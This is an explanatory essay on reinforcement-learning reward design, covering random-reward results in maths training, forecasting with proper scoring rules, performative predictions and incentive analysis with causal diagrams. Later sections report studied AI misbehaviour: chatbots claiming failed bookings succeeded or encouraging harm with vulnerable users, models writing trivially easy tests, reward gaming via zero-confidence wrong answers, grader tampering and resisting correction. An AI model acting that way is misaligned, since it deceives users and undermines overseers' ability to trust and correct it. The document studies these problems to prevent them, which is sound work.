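Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on harder problems, its score fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

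To explain this pattern, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards, the group mean is 0.75 and each correct answer scores 0.25 above it, or 3 in total. Their formula gives an average loss of 3 under random rewards, so on average no credit is left. The same is true for any number of correct answers. The theory may help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they should rise.

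### Problems the model had seen before

A model may also have memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

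This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. To test whether this contamination explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a dataset of new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, and trained models on the 5-step and 10-step problems.

With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains on the 5-step problems were small and gradually disappeared as the problems got longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

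The experiment doesn't fully separate memory from other explanations, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Wu and colleagues argue that training retrieves memorised answers because clipping favours tokens that are already very likely. On the 10-step problems, they say, a typical token has a probability of 0.5, and clipping has little effect. A model might be as confident on new problems of a familiar kind as it is on MATH-500, and random rewards might then help without any memorised answers. The weak results on the 2025 AIME problems suggest otherwise, but that test has only 30 questions.

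Chen and colleagues argue that memorised problems can't explain the gains, because their Llama model improved while the possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. This suggests that having seen the problems isn't enough to produce the gains. But the result doesn't show that a model can gain as much without having seen them, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of contamination in both the base model and the teacher of their Llama model.

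*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. But its tests treat a problem as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem would also meet this criterion if the model had merely adopted a better way of answering.

### A starting score that was too low

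The 49.4% starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts.

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The model's default instructions | 49.4% |
| A short label that identifies the text as a maths problem | 55.8% |
| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% |
| Instructions from another training project | 63.2% |
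| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

After training on random rewards, the model scored 70.8% with the default prompt. Meaningless text therefore produced nearly the same improvement without changing the model's weights. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it already had without the official chat format, which adds markers and instructions around each problem.

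All four alternative prompts beat the default, so the default may have been an unusually bad starting point from which even undirected changes tended to help. This can happen even when the average update is zero. In the two-action example, the logistic policy at w = −2 chooses the better action with probability 0.12. A random step of 1 up or down changes this to 0.27 or 0.05. The average rises to 0.16 because the step up raises the probability more than the step down lowers it. At w = 2 the opposite happens, and the average falls from 0.88 to 0.84.

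The prediction that a measure made only of outside factors gives no expected improvement holds when steps are very small, because the expected update is zero. Larger random steps can still help a policy that starts badly. This effect could explain why some runs improved without clipping, although nobody has established that it does. In this simple model, random steps lower the average of any probability that starts above one half, so clipping is a better explanation for the rise in code from 65% to 95.6%.

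### Where the direction came from

The coin tosses carried no information about the answers, so the improvement must have come from the model, the algorithm and chance. Most of the evidence fits the explanation that training moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a poor way of answering to a better one it already had. The default prompt left a lot of room for this change, and memorised problems probably increased the resulting gain on MATH-500. Clipping can push training in a consistent direction, but replications conflict, so it is unclear how much of the gain clipping caused.

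In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The prediction therefore still holds for a rule that follows the policy gradient in small steps, which GRPO with clipping does not do. So a higher score after training is not enough to show that the reward was informative, even if the improvement is large and repeatable.

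### Random reward as a control

To claim that a model learned from a measure, a developer needs to compare the model with one trained on an uninformative version of the same measure. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a diagnostic control. In the original experiment, the score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that the model learned from the correct rewards.

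Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each problem would be a better control than a coin toss, which changes the amount of training as well as its content. With a fair coin and 16 answers, almost every group contains both reward values, whereas the real rewards leave many groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Shuffling would keep each group's mean and standard deviation, but the rewards would no longer depend on which answer was better.

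The two sets of runs should use the same starting model, prompt, clipping and number of updates, with several random seeds each. The developer should test the starting model with a good prompt and use problems newer than the model. Otherwise, even a real difference between the two sets may come from better formatting or recall. Repeating the comparison on another model family would show whether the result is specific to the first.

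The same control is useful when training doesn't change the weights. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model attempts a problem repeatedly and reads messages about its reward between attempts. Qwen2.5-7B did better with real messages than with spurious ones, but even spurious messages gave better results than the ordinary method, which has no messages. According to the paper, if a model always fails a problem, a message that its answer is wrong happens to be true and can lead it to reconsider. Comparing real messages only with the ordinary method would have made this benefit look like an effect of the reward too.

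## Forecasting events the model cannot affect

In the runs with random rewards, chance decided the reward regardless of what the model wrote. Chance also plays a large part in elections, interest rates and football results, which the model doesn't control. A model can still learn to forecast them because it controls the probability it reports, and the reward depends on how that probability compares with the outcome.

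### The part of the loss a forecaster controls

The usual measure is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. If the true chance of the event is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared error in the report. The second comes from the randomness of the event, and no report can change it. With a true chance of 0.7 and a report of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A report of 0.7 would still have an expected loss of 0.21.

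The part of the expected loss beyond the forecaster's control, p(1 − p), doesn't distort learning because it doesn't affect the slope with respect to q, which is 2(q − p). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the slope is −0.4, so a higher report would reduce the expected loss. The training program has no access to p, but it can calculate 2(q − y) after each event. This is −1 if the event happens and +1 if it doesn't, and the average is 0.7 · (−1) + 0.3 · 1 = −0.4. Three times in ten, the calculated slope moves the report in the wrong direction, but its average equals the slope of the expected loss.

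This works because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. The absolute error |q − y| is not, although it looks just as reasonable. With p = 0.7 its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would teach the model to claim certainty.

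The "true chance" here means the chance given the evidence the forecaster has. Suppose more research would change that chance from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average of p(1 − p) would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17. A model that can search for evidence therefore has some control over the second part too. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a forecaster's avoidable loss into an information gap, due to evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to poor use of the evidence it did find.

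### How little one event reveals

Suppose two forecasters report 0.6 and 0.7 for events with a true chance of 0.7. The second forecaster's squared error is 0.01 lower per event on average. On a single event, it is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't, so the first forecaster scores better on three events in ten. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. To estimate the average difference with a standard error half its size, a developer needs 336 independent events. If the first forecaster had reported 0.65, the developer would need 1,344. The general formula is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true chance and d is the error in the first forecaster's report. Real questions often depend on the same election or the same war, so the developer needs more of them.

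Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't solve this problem. Unlike eight attempts at a maths problem, which show how often the model solves it, eight forecasts of an election are all scored against the same result. If the predicted event happens, the highest probability gets the best score, even if it was far too high. The model can learn how high its forecasts should be only from other questions.

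One way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay 100 cents if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available approximation of the true chance. If the price equalled the true chance, every question would give the slope 2(q − p) without noise. But if the price is 65 cents when the true chance is 70%, training leads the model to report 0.65. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe using prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias. Training a model only to match prices would also not reward it for forecasting better than the market.

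### How normalisation produces overconfidence

For maths problems, GRPO's division by the standard deviation mainly changes how much weight each problem gets, but for forecasts it can change which probability the model learns to report. For example, an event might have a true probability of 0.7, and a group might contain two reports, 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
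|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the report 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Loss of the report 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 before the division | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.015 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The raw score favours 0.8, because 0.9 scores slightly higher than 0.8 when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't. In a group of two, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the rewards, so dividing by it turns every comparison into +1 or −1, regardless of the size of the difference. The forecast of 0.9 therefore gets +1 seven times in ten.

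In larger groups, the division preserves the relative sizes of the differences within a group, but it still treats the two outcomes differently. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it divides each outcome's weight by roughly the spread of the rewards under that outcome. When reports cluster around 0.7, their scores spread out more than twice as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence the most.

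Ye and colleagues express the effect as a shifted target. For a yes-or-no question, a large group and reports that cluster closely around q, their formula reduces to

target = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

When p = 0.7 and reports are around 0.7, training pulls the reports towards 0.845. By the time they reach 0.845, the target has risen to 0.93. For any p above one half, the target stays above the reports until they reach the highest value available. The logarithmic score gives the same formula, so switching to it doesn't help.

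Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the reported probabilities to the 99% maximum in categories where the true probability was above one half, and to the 1% minimum in the others. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Clipping, which may have caused random rewards to push training in a consistent direction, made almost no difference here, even with a very strict limit.

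They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

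Ye and colleagues say that with three or more possible outcomes, the division may also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. In their own runs, it made forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier and the logarithmic score got worse over training, whichever was used as the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. The simple remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing.

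### Learning from prediction-market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions that another language model had generated, mostly from news articles.

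The experiments compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's mean. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes themselves.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, this fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish, unexpected language changes and missing explanations.

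The test used 1,265 Polymarket questions. To prevent leaks, every test forecast was for a date after the last training question resolved, and another model looked for news stories that gave away the answer.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
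| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model. ReMax reduced the untrained model's loss by 0.025, but a forecaster with the market's information could have reduced it by at least 0.064, because even the market's score of 0.151 includes some avoidable error. The ReMax result used far more training questions than the first experiment and combined seven forecasts, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. ReMax trained on the original 10,000 questions had scored 0.199.

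Small differences are also hard to detect. On these 1,265 questions, ReMax's lead of 0.011 over o1 was statistically significant, but the other model's lead of 0.010 was not.

In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had each model bet on every question at the market price plus one cent. ReMax earned $52 on bets that cost $433, while o1 earned $39. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents. Its forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices lacked, even though the prices were much more accurate overall.

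### Forecasting models since late 2025

Later projects have used larger models and let them do more research. Mantic, a British forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes the results. Mantic also used the Brier score without the division. On a scale where always reporting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. Two forecasts rarely get exactly the same score, so few groups had zero variance, and groups of eight were large enough.

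Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and report probabilities. The model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, so 1,028 events gave 3,965 forecasts to score. On questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6. (This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so the figures aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues'.) A model trained with only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on the extra dates shows the model what to report when it has less evidence, though it adds no new outcomes. It helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

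To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles it had found, and gave the trained model the articles its untrained version had found. Better use of the same articles improved the Brier score by about 0.06, and better articles improved it by 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from closing the reporting gap.

Smaller models have improved too. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions reduced the calibration error of a version of Qwen3.5 from 0.185 to 0.128 and put it narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Before training, the model submitted forecasts for only 79% of questions, so part of the improvement came from learning to answer at all. Question quality also matters. *Curating the Future* reports that models got worse when trained directly on questions generated from daily news but improved when trained on a carefully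 selected set.

All these projects used events that had already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on events whose outcomes are not yet known. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's answers and updates the model when the events resolve. This removes the risk that the answer is already in the data, but it delays the rewards.

Good scores still don't guarantee good reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast can be wrong. Some developers therefore also reward the quality of the research, judged against a list of criteria. This provides feedback sooner than waiting for the event, but it depends on having the right criteria.

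### AI forecasters and people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but a comparison with current superforecasters would be more convincing.

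An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time on September 5th, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article notes that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. The four best individual forecasters were all human.

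Market prices remain harder to beat. Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench questions for which forecasters had received the current market price. After allowing for the large number of forecasters, none had reliably beaten the price, and most had done worse than if they had copied it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions about what would happen if somebody took a particular action. That result was about a year old at the time of writing, and a newer test was still in preparation.

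The best AI systems are now close to the best people on short-term questions. But this is weak evidence about training on outcomes, because many of the strongest systems combine general-purpose models with research tools. Mantic wrote in March that, to its knowledge, the models in the most successful systems had not been specially trained to forecast. Comparisons of the same model before and after training are better evidence.

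### When the forecaster can influence the event

McCarthy assumed in 1956 that forecasters can't influence the event they predict, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules has done the same. The assumption fails even when a model simply answers a question and then reports how likely its answer is to be right. The model has control over whether the answer is right, because it can choose one that is certain to be wrong.

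Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss of the reported confidence. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more on average. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier loss, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average when the model reports 30%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested both rewards on a toy task. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% of answers right.

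Forecasts can also influence events by changing what people do. Economists and computer scientists call such forecasts performative. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank may fail because of the forecast.

Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8q after a report of q. The only accurate report is 0.5, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A report of 0 leads to a chance of 0.1, and a report of 1 leads to a chance of 0.9. Both reports are off by 0.1, but their expected loss is only 0.10 because they make the event much more predictable. The term p(1 − p), which the forecaster could not control before, falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

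If the bank is a little weaker, so that a report of q gives it a 0.12 + 0.8q chance of failing, the expected loss is 0.12 for a report of 0 and 0.08 for a report of 1. The report of 1 then gets the best score, and it makes the bank almost certain to fail. The forecaster doesn't need to plan this, because a policy gradient raises expected reward through any effect the forecaster's actions have on it, including their effect on the bank's customers.

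*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in the paper's model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report a fixed point if it is accurate after people have reacted to it, and proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, but this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes.

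Such a rule may be hard to learn from even with two outcomes. In the first bank example, one suitable reward is e^(100q)(1.01 − q) if the bank fails and e^(100q)(0.01 − q) if it survives. The report with the highest expected reward is then 0.54, which leads to a 0.532 chance of failure. But raising a report by 0.1 multiplies the exponential factor by about 22,000, so a few high reports would dominate the updates. The rule gives the right incentive in theory, but estimating its gradient from samples could take an impractical number of events.

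A developer could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the bank's chance of failure at each level of withdrawals. If the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, these chances don't depend on what the forecaster reports, so accurate answers exist. But an ordinary score may still reward a forecast that steers withdrawals to a level where the result is easy to predict.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

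Stuart Armstrong proposed restoring the original assumption by hiding some of the forecasts. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes his design, the "counterfactual oracle", in which a random process occasionally erases the forecast before anyone sees it, and the system is scored only when this happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to influence events because what happens after people read a forecast has no effect on the reward.

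The first drawback is that the process yields little scored data. If it erases one forecast in a hundred, collecting 336 scored events takes about 33,600 forecasts. Users also have to do without the erased forecasts, which may be the ones they need most.

Somebody must still measure the outcome when the system's answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and never see the answer, they have to test the treatment, or the system can't receive a correct score. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's forecast, and that forecast could be self-fulfilling too.

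Finally, the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 without a forecast. The oracle reports 0.2, and the customers' reaction raises it to 0.26. Users may want this kind of forecast when it serves as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prove false, because people act on it. The paper also describes a version of the oracle in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so users can read every answer. The accuracy of the forecasts then depends on how well the system can model a world in which nobody reads them.

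Training on past events, like Armstrong's design, prevents forecasts from affecting outcomes, but it does not require hiding anything from users. When Turtel and colleagues' model forecast the answers to questions from Polymarket's archive, the results already existed. Training on open events keeps this protection only if nobody acts on the forecasts before the events resolve. A company that sells its model's forecasts and also trains on how they turn out would lose this protection.

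## Measures that a system should not be able to influence

A company that trains a model on how its published forecasts turn out has to worry that publishing them will change the outcomes. Similarly, a recommender should find articles that suit its users' tastes without changing those tastes, and a coding agent should solve a task without altering the program that grades its work. In most of the earlier cases, a system's lack of control over part of its reward slowed learning, but in these cases the designer wants the system to lack that control.

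The system still needs some influence on its reward, since clicks should rise when a recommender chooses better articles. But the same reward can rise in more than one way. Suppose a news site shows a user one article a day for two days, and the reward is the number of clicks. The user clicks on a calm article with probability 0.5 and on an angry one with probability 0.4. Seeing an angry article on the first day raises the chance of clicking on another angry one to 0.8. On the second day, the recommender shows whichever kind the user is more likely to click.

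Starting with a calm article gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks on average, and starting with an angry one gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so training on total clicks favours the angry article. If the user's tastes had stayed the same, starting with the angry article would have got only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks. Its whole advantage comes from changing the user's tastes, which the click count doesn't show.

### A graphical test for unwanted incentives

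A causal influence diagram shows the routes by which a system's decision can affect its reward. It represents the decision, the reward and other relevant variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has over a variable X when it can affect its reward through X.

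To test for the incentive, imagine that the system makes its best decision, but that X takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. Write U for the reward after the best decision, and U(X_d) for the reward after this substitution. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E( U(X_d) ) ≠ E( U )

In the example, the best first decision is to show the angry article, which gives an expected reward of 1.2. If the user's second-day tastes were replaced with those that would have followed a calm article, the expected reward would fall to 0.9, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's tastes.

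The graphical test needs no numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the reward. Their recommender has the following arrows:

- The user's original opinions affect the system's model of the user, which affects the posts it shows.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later opinions.
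- The posts and the later opinions both affect clicks, which are the reward.

The posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts don't affect them. An earlier definition would still have counted them as something the system has an incentive to influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that this definition overstated incentives by including events that an agent can't bring about. The posts might also affect how well the user sleeps, but if sleep has no effect on clicks, the system has no incentive to disturb it, though it could still do so as a side effect.

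The test shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and the designer has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. If the diagram omits the arrow from posts to later opinions, the recommender will pass even if the posts it shows do change those opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original tastes. Changing the user's tastes then doesn't increase the reward. But the model has to keep predicting what the original user would have clicked. If the company keeps retraining it on recent clicks, it will learn the figure of 0.8 for angry articles, and the incentive to change the user's tastes will return.

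### Learners that found a hidden incentive

A learning rule might not respond to an incentive that the diagram allows. If the recommender learns only from the click on the article it has just shown, it will prefer the calm article, which has the higher chance of a click (0.5 versus 0.4). *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this protection can fail even if the designer never changes the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, for example by changing its users.

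In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that learns only from the current reward should therefore never cooperate, and agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the program copied them. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting in the same way.

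Q-learning, the method used in the mobile network, could fail without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so the current move got credit for a reward that the previous one had earned. The current move can't affect the previous one, but the correlation between them was enough to cause this error.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster than ordinary training did. This was true only of recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited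 from its own earlier actions, worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The networks were tiny and the users artificial, so the 60% figure has no meaning outside the simulation. The result does show that a test on a weak learner can miss an incentive that affects a stronger one.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out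 the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this last set-up unrealistic.

In another experiment, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Only users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on it rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

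The booking and therapy experiments need different remedies. The booking assistant raised its rating by giving the user a false belief, which a designer could try to prevent. The therapist replied only once and didn't need to change anybody, because it found people who already rated bad advice highly. The fault was in the measure, so removing the incentive to change users would not have corrected it.

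Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the ratings to be exploitable, so the experiments show how training responds to such ratings but don't measure how many real users give them.

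### Ignoring one route to the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the reward but ignoring any part of it that the system gets through an unwanted causal path. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm, as with a user's political beliefs. The training program estimates how the delicate part would have developed after some default action, then calculates the reward as if it had developed that way.

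For the news site, the default might be to show nothing on the first day, which leaves the user's tastes unchanged. Starting with the angry article is then worth 0.9 and starting with the calm one is worth 1.0, so the recommender chooses the calm one. The recommender can still respond to tastes that change for other reasons. For example, if a friend gets the user interested in angry articles, it will recommend them.

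Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. With the path-specific objective, the program calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. The method removes the incentive to push the person but doesn't reward avoiding accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path.

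They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' recommender. Users' tastes changed less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still changed, as they did even when articles were recommended at random. In the two-day example, if the user had clicked on angry articles with probability 0.6 from the start, the path-specific objective would also have favoured showing them, and the user's tastes would still have shifted. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate part of the world is enough only if that part can withstand unintended influence.

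The designer also has to estimate how tastes would have developed if the system had taken the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure an effect along only some of the causal routes, so the method needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Graders that the system can reach

A system may also be able to tamper with the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A coding agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the grader so that every solution passes, and with the inputs if it gives an unchanged grader a false test log.

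One way to remove an agent's incentive to rewrite its grader is to judge future results with the current reward function. The agent predicts the state of the world that a plan would produce and scores it with today's grader, even if the plan would change the grader. Suppose an honest solution would pass 70% of the tests, while an altered grader would report 100% for an empty file. Today's grader gives the empty file 0, so the agent gains nothing by altering the grader. This is a path-specific objective that holds the grader fixed.

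The remedy suits systems that plan by predicting results. A policy gradient uses whatever number it receives, so training can reinforce tampering whether or not the policy aims for reward. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep a clean copy of the grader out of the agent's reach and use it to rescore the work. A clean copy doesn't help if the log it scores is false. An agent that plans with a fixed grader also assigns no value to genuine corrections to that grader. If it expects a correction to change its later behaviour, it may even score better by the old standard if it prevents the correction.

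### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to prepare for later rewards at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still pursue long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary training creates incentives to control all later states and rewards, whereas MONA does not. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

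In the first MONA experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but did better on the separate tests.

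For example, suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point in the first step. The second step adds the share of tests the program passes, which is 0.9 for easy tests and 0.6 for thorough ones. Ordinary training counts both steps, so it favours easy tests by 1.9 to 1.6. MONA counts only the first step, so it favours neither and the model keeps whatever habits it had. To encourage thorough tests, the overseer would have to reward coverage.

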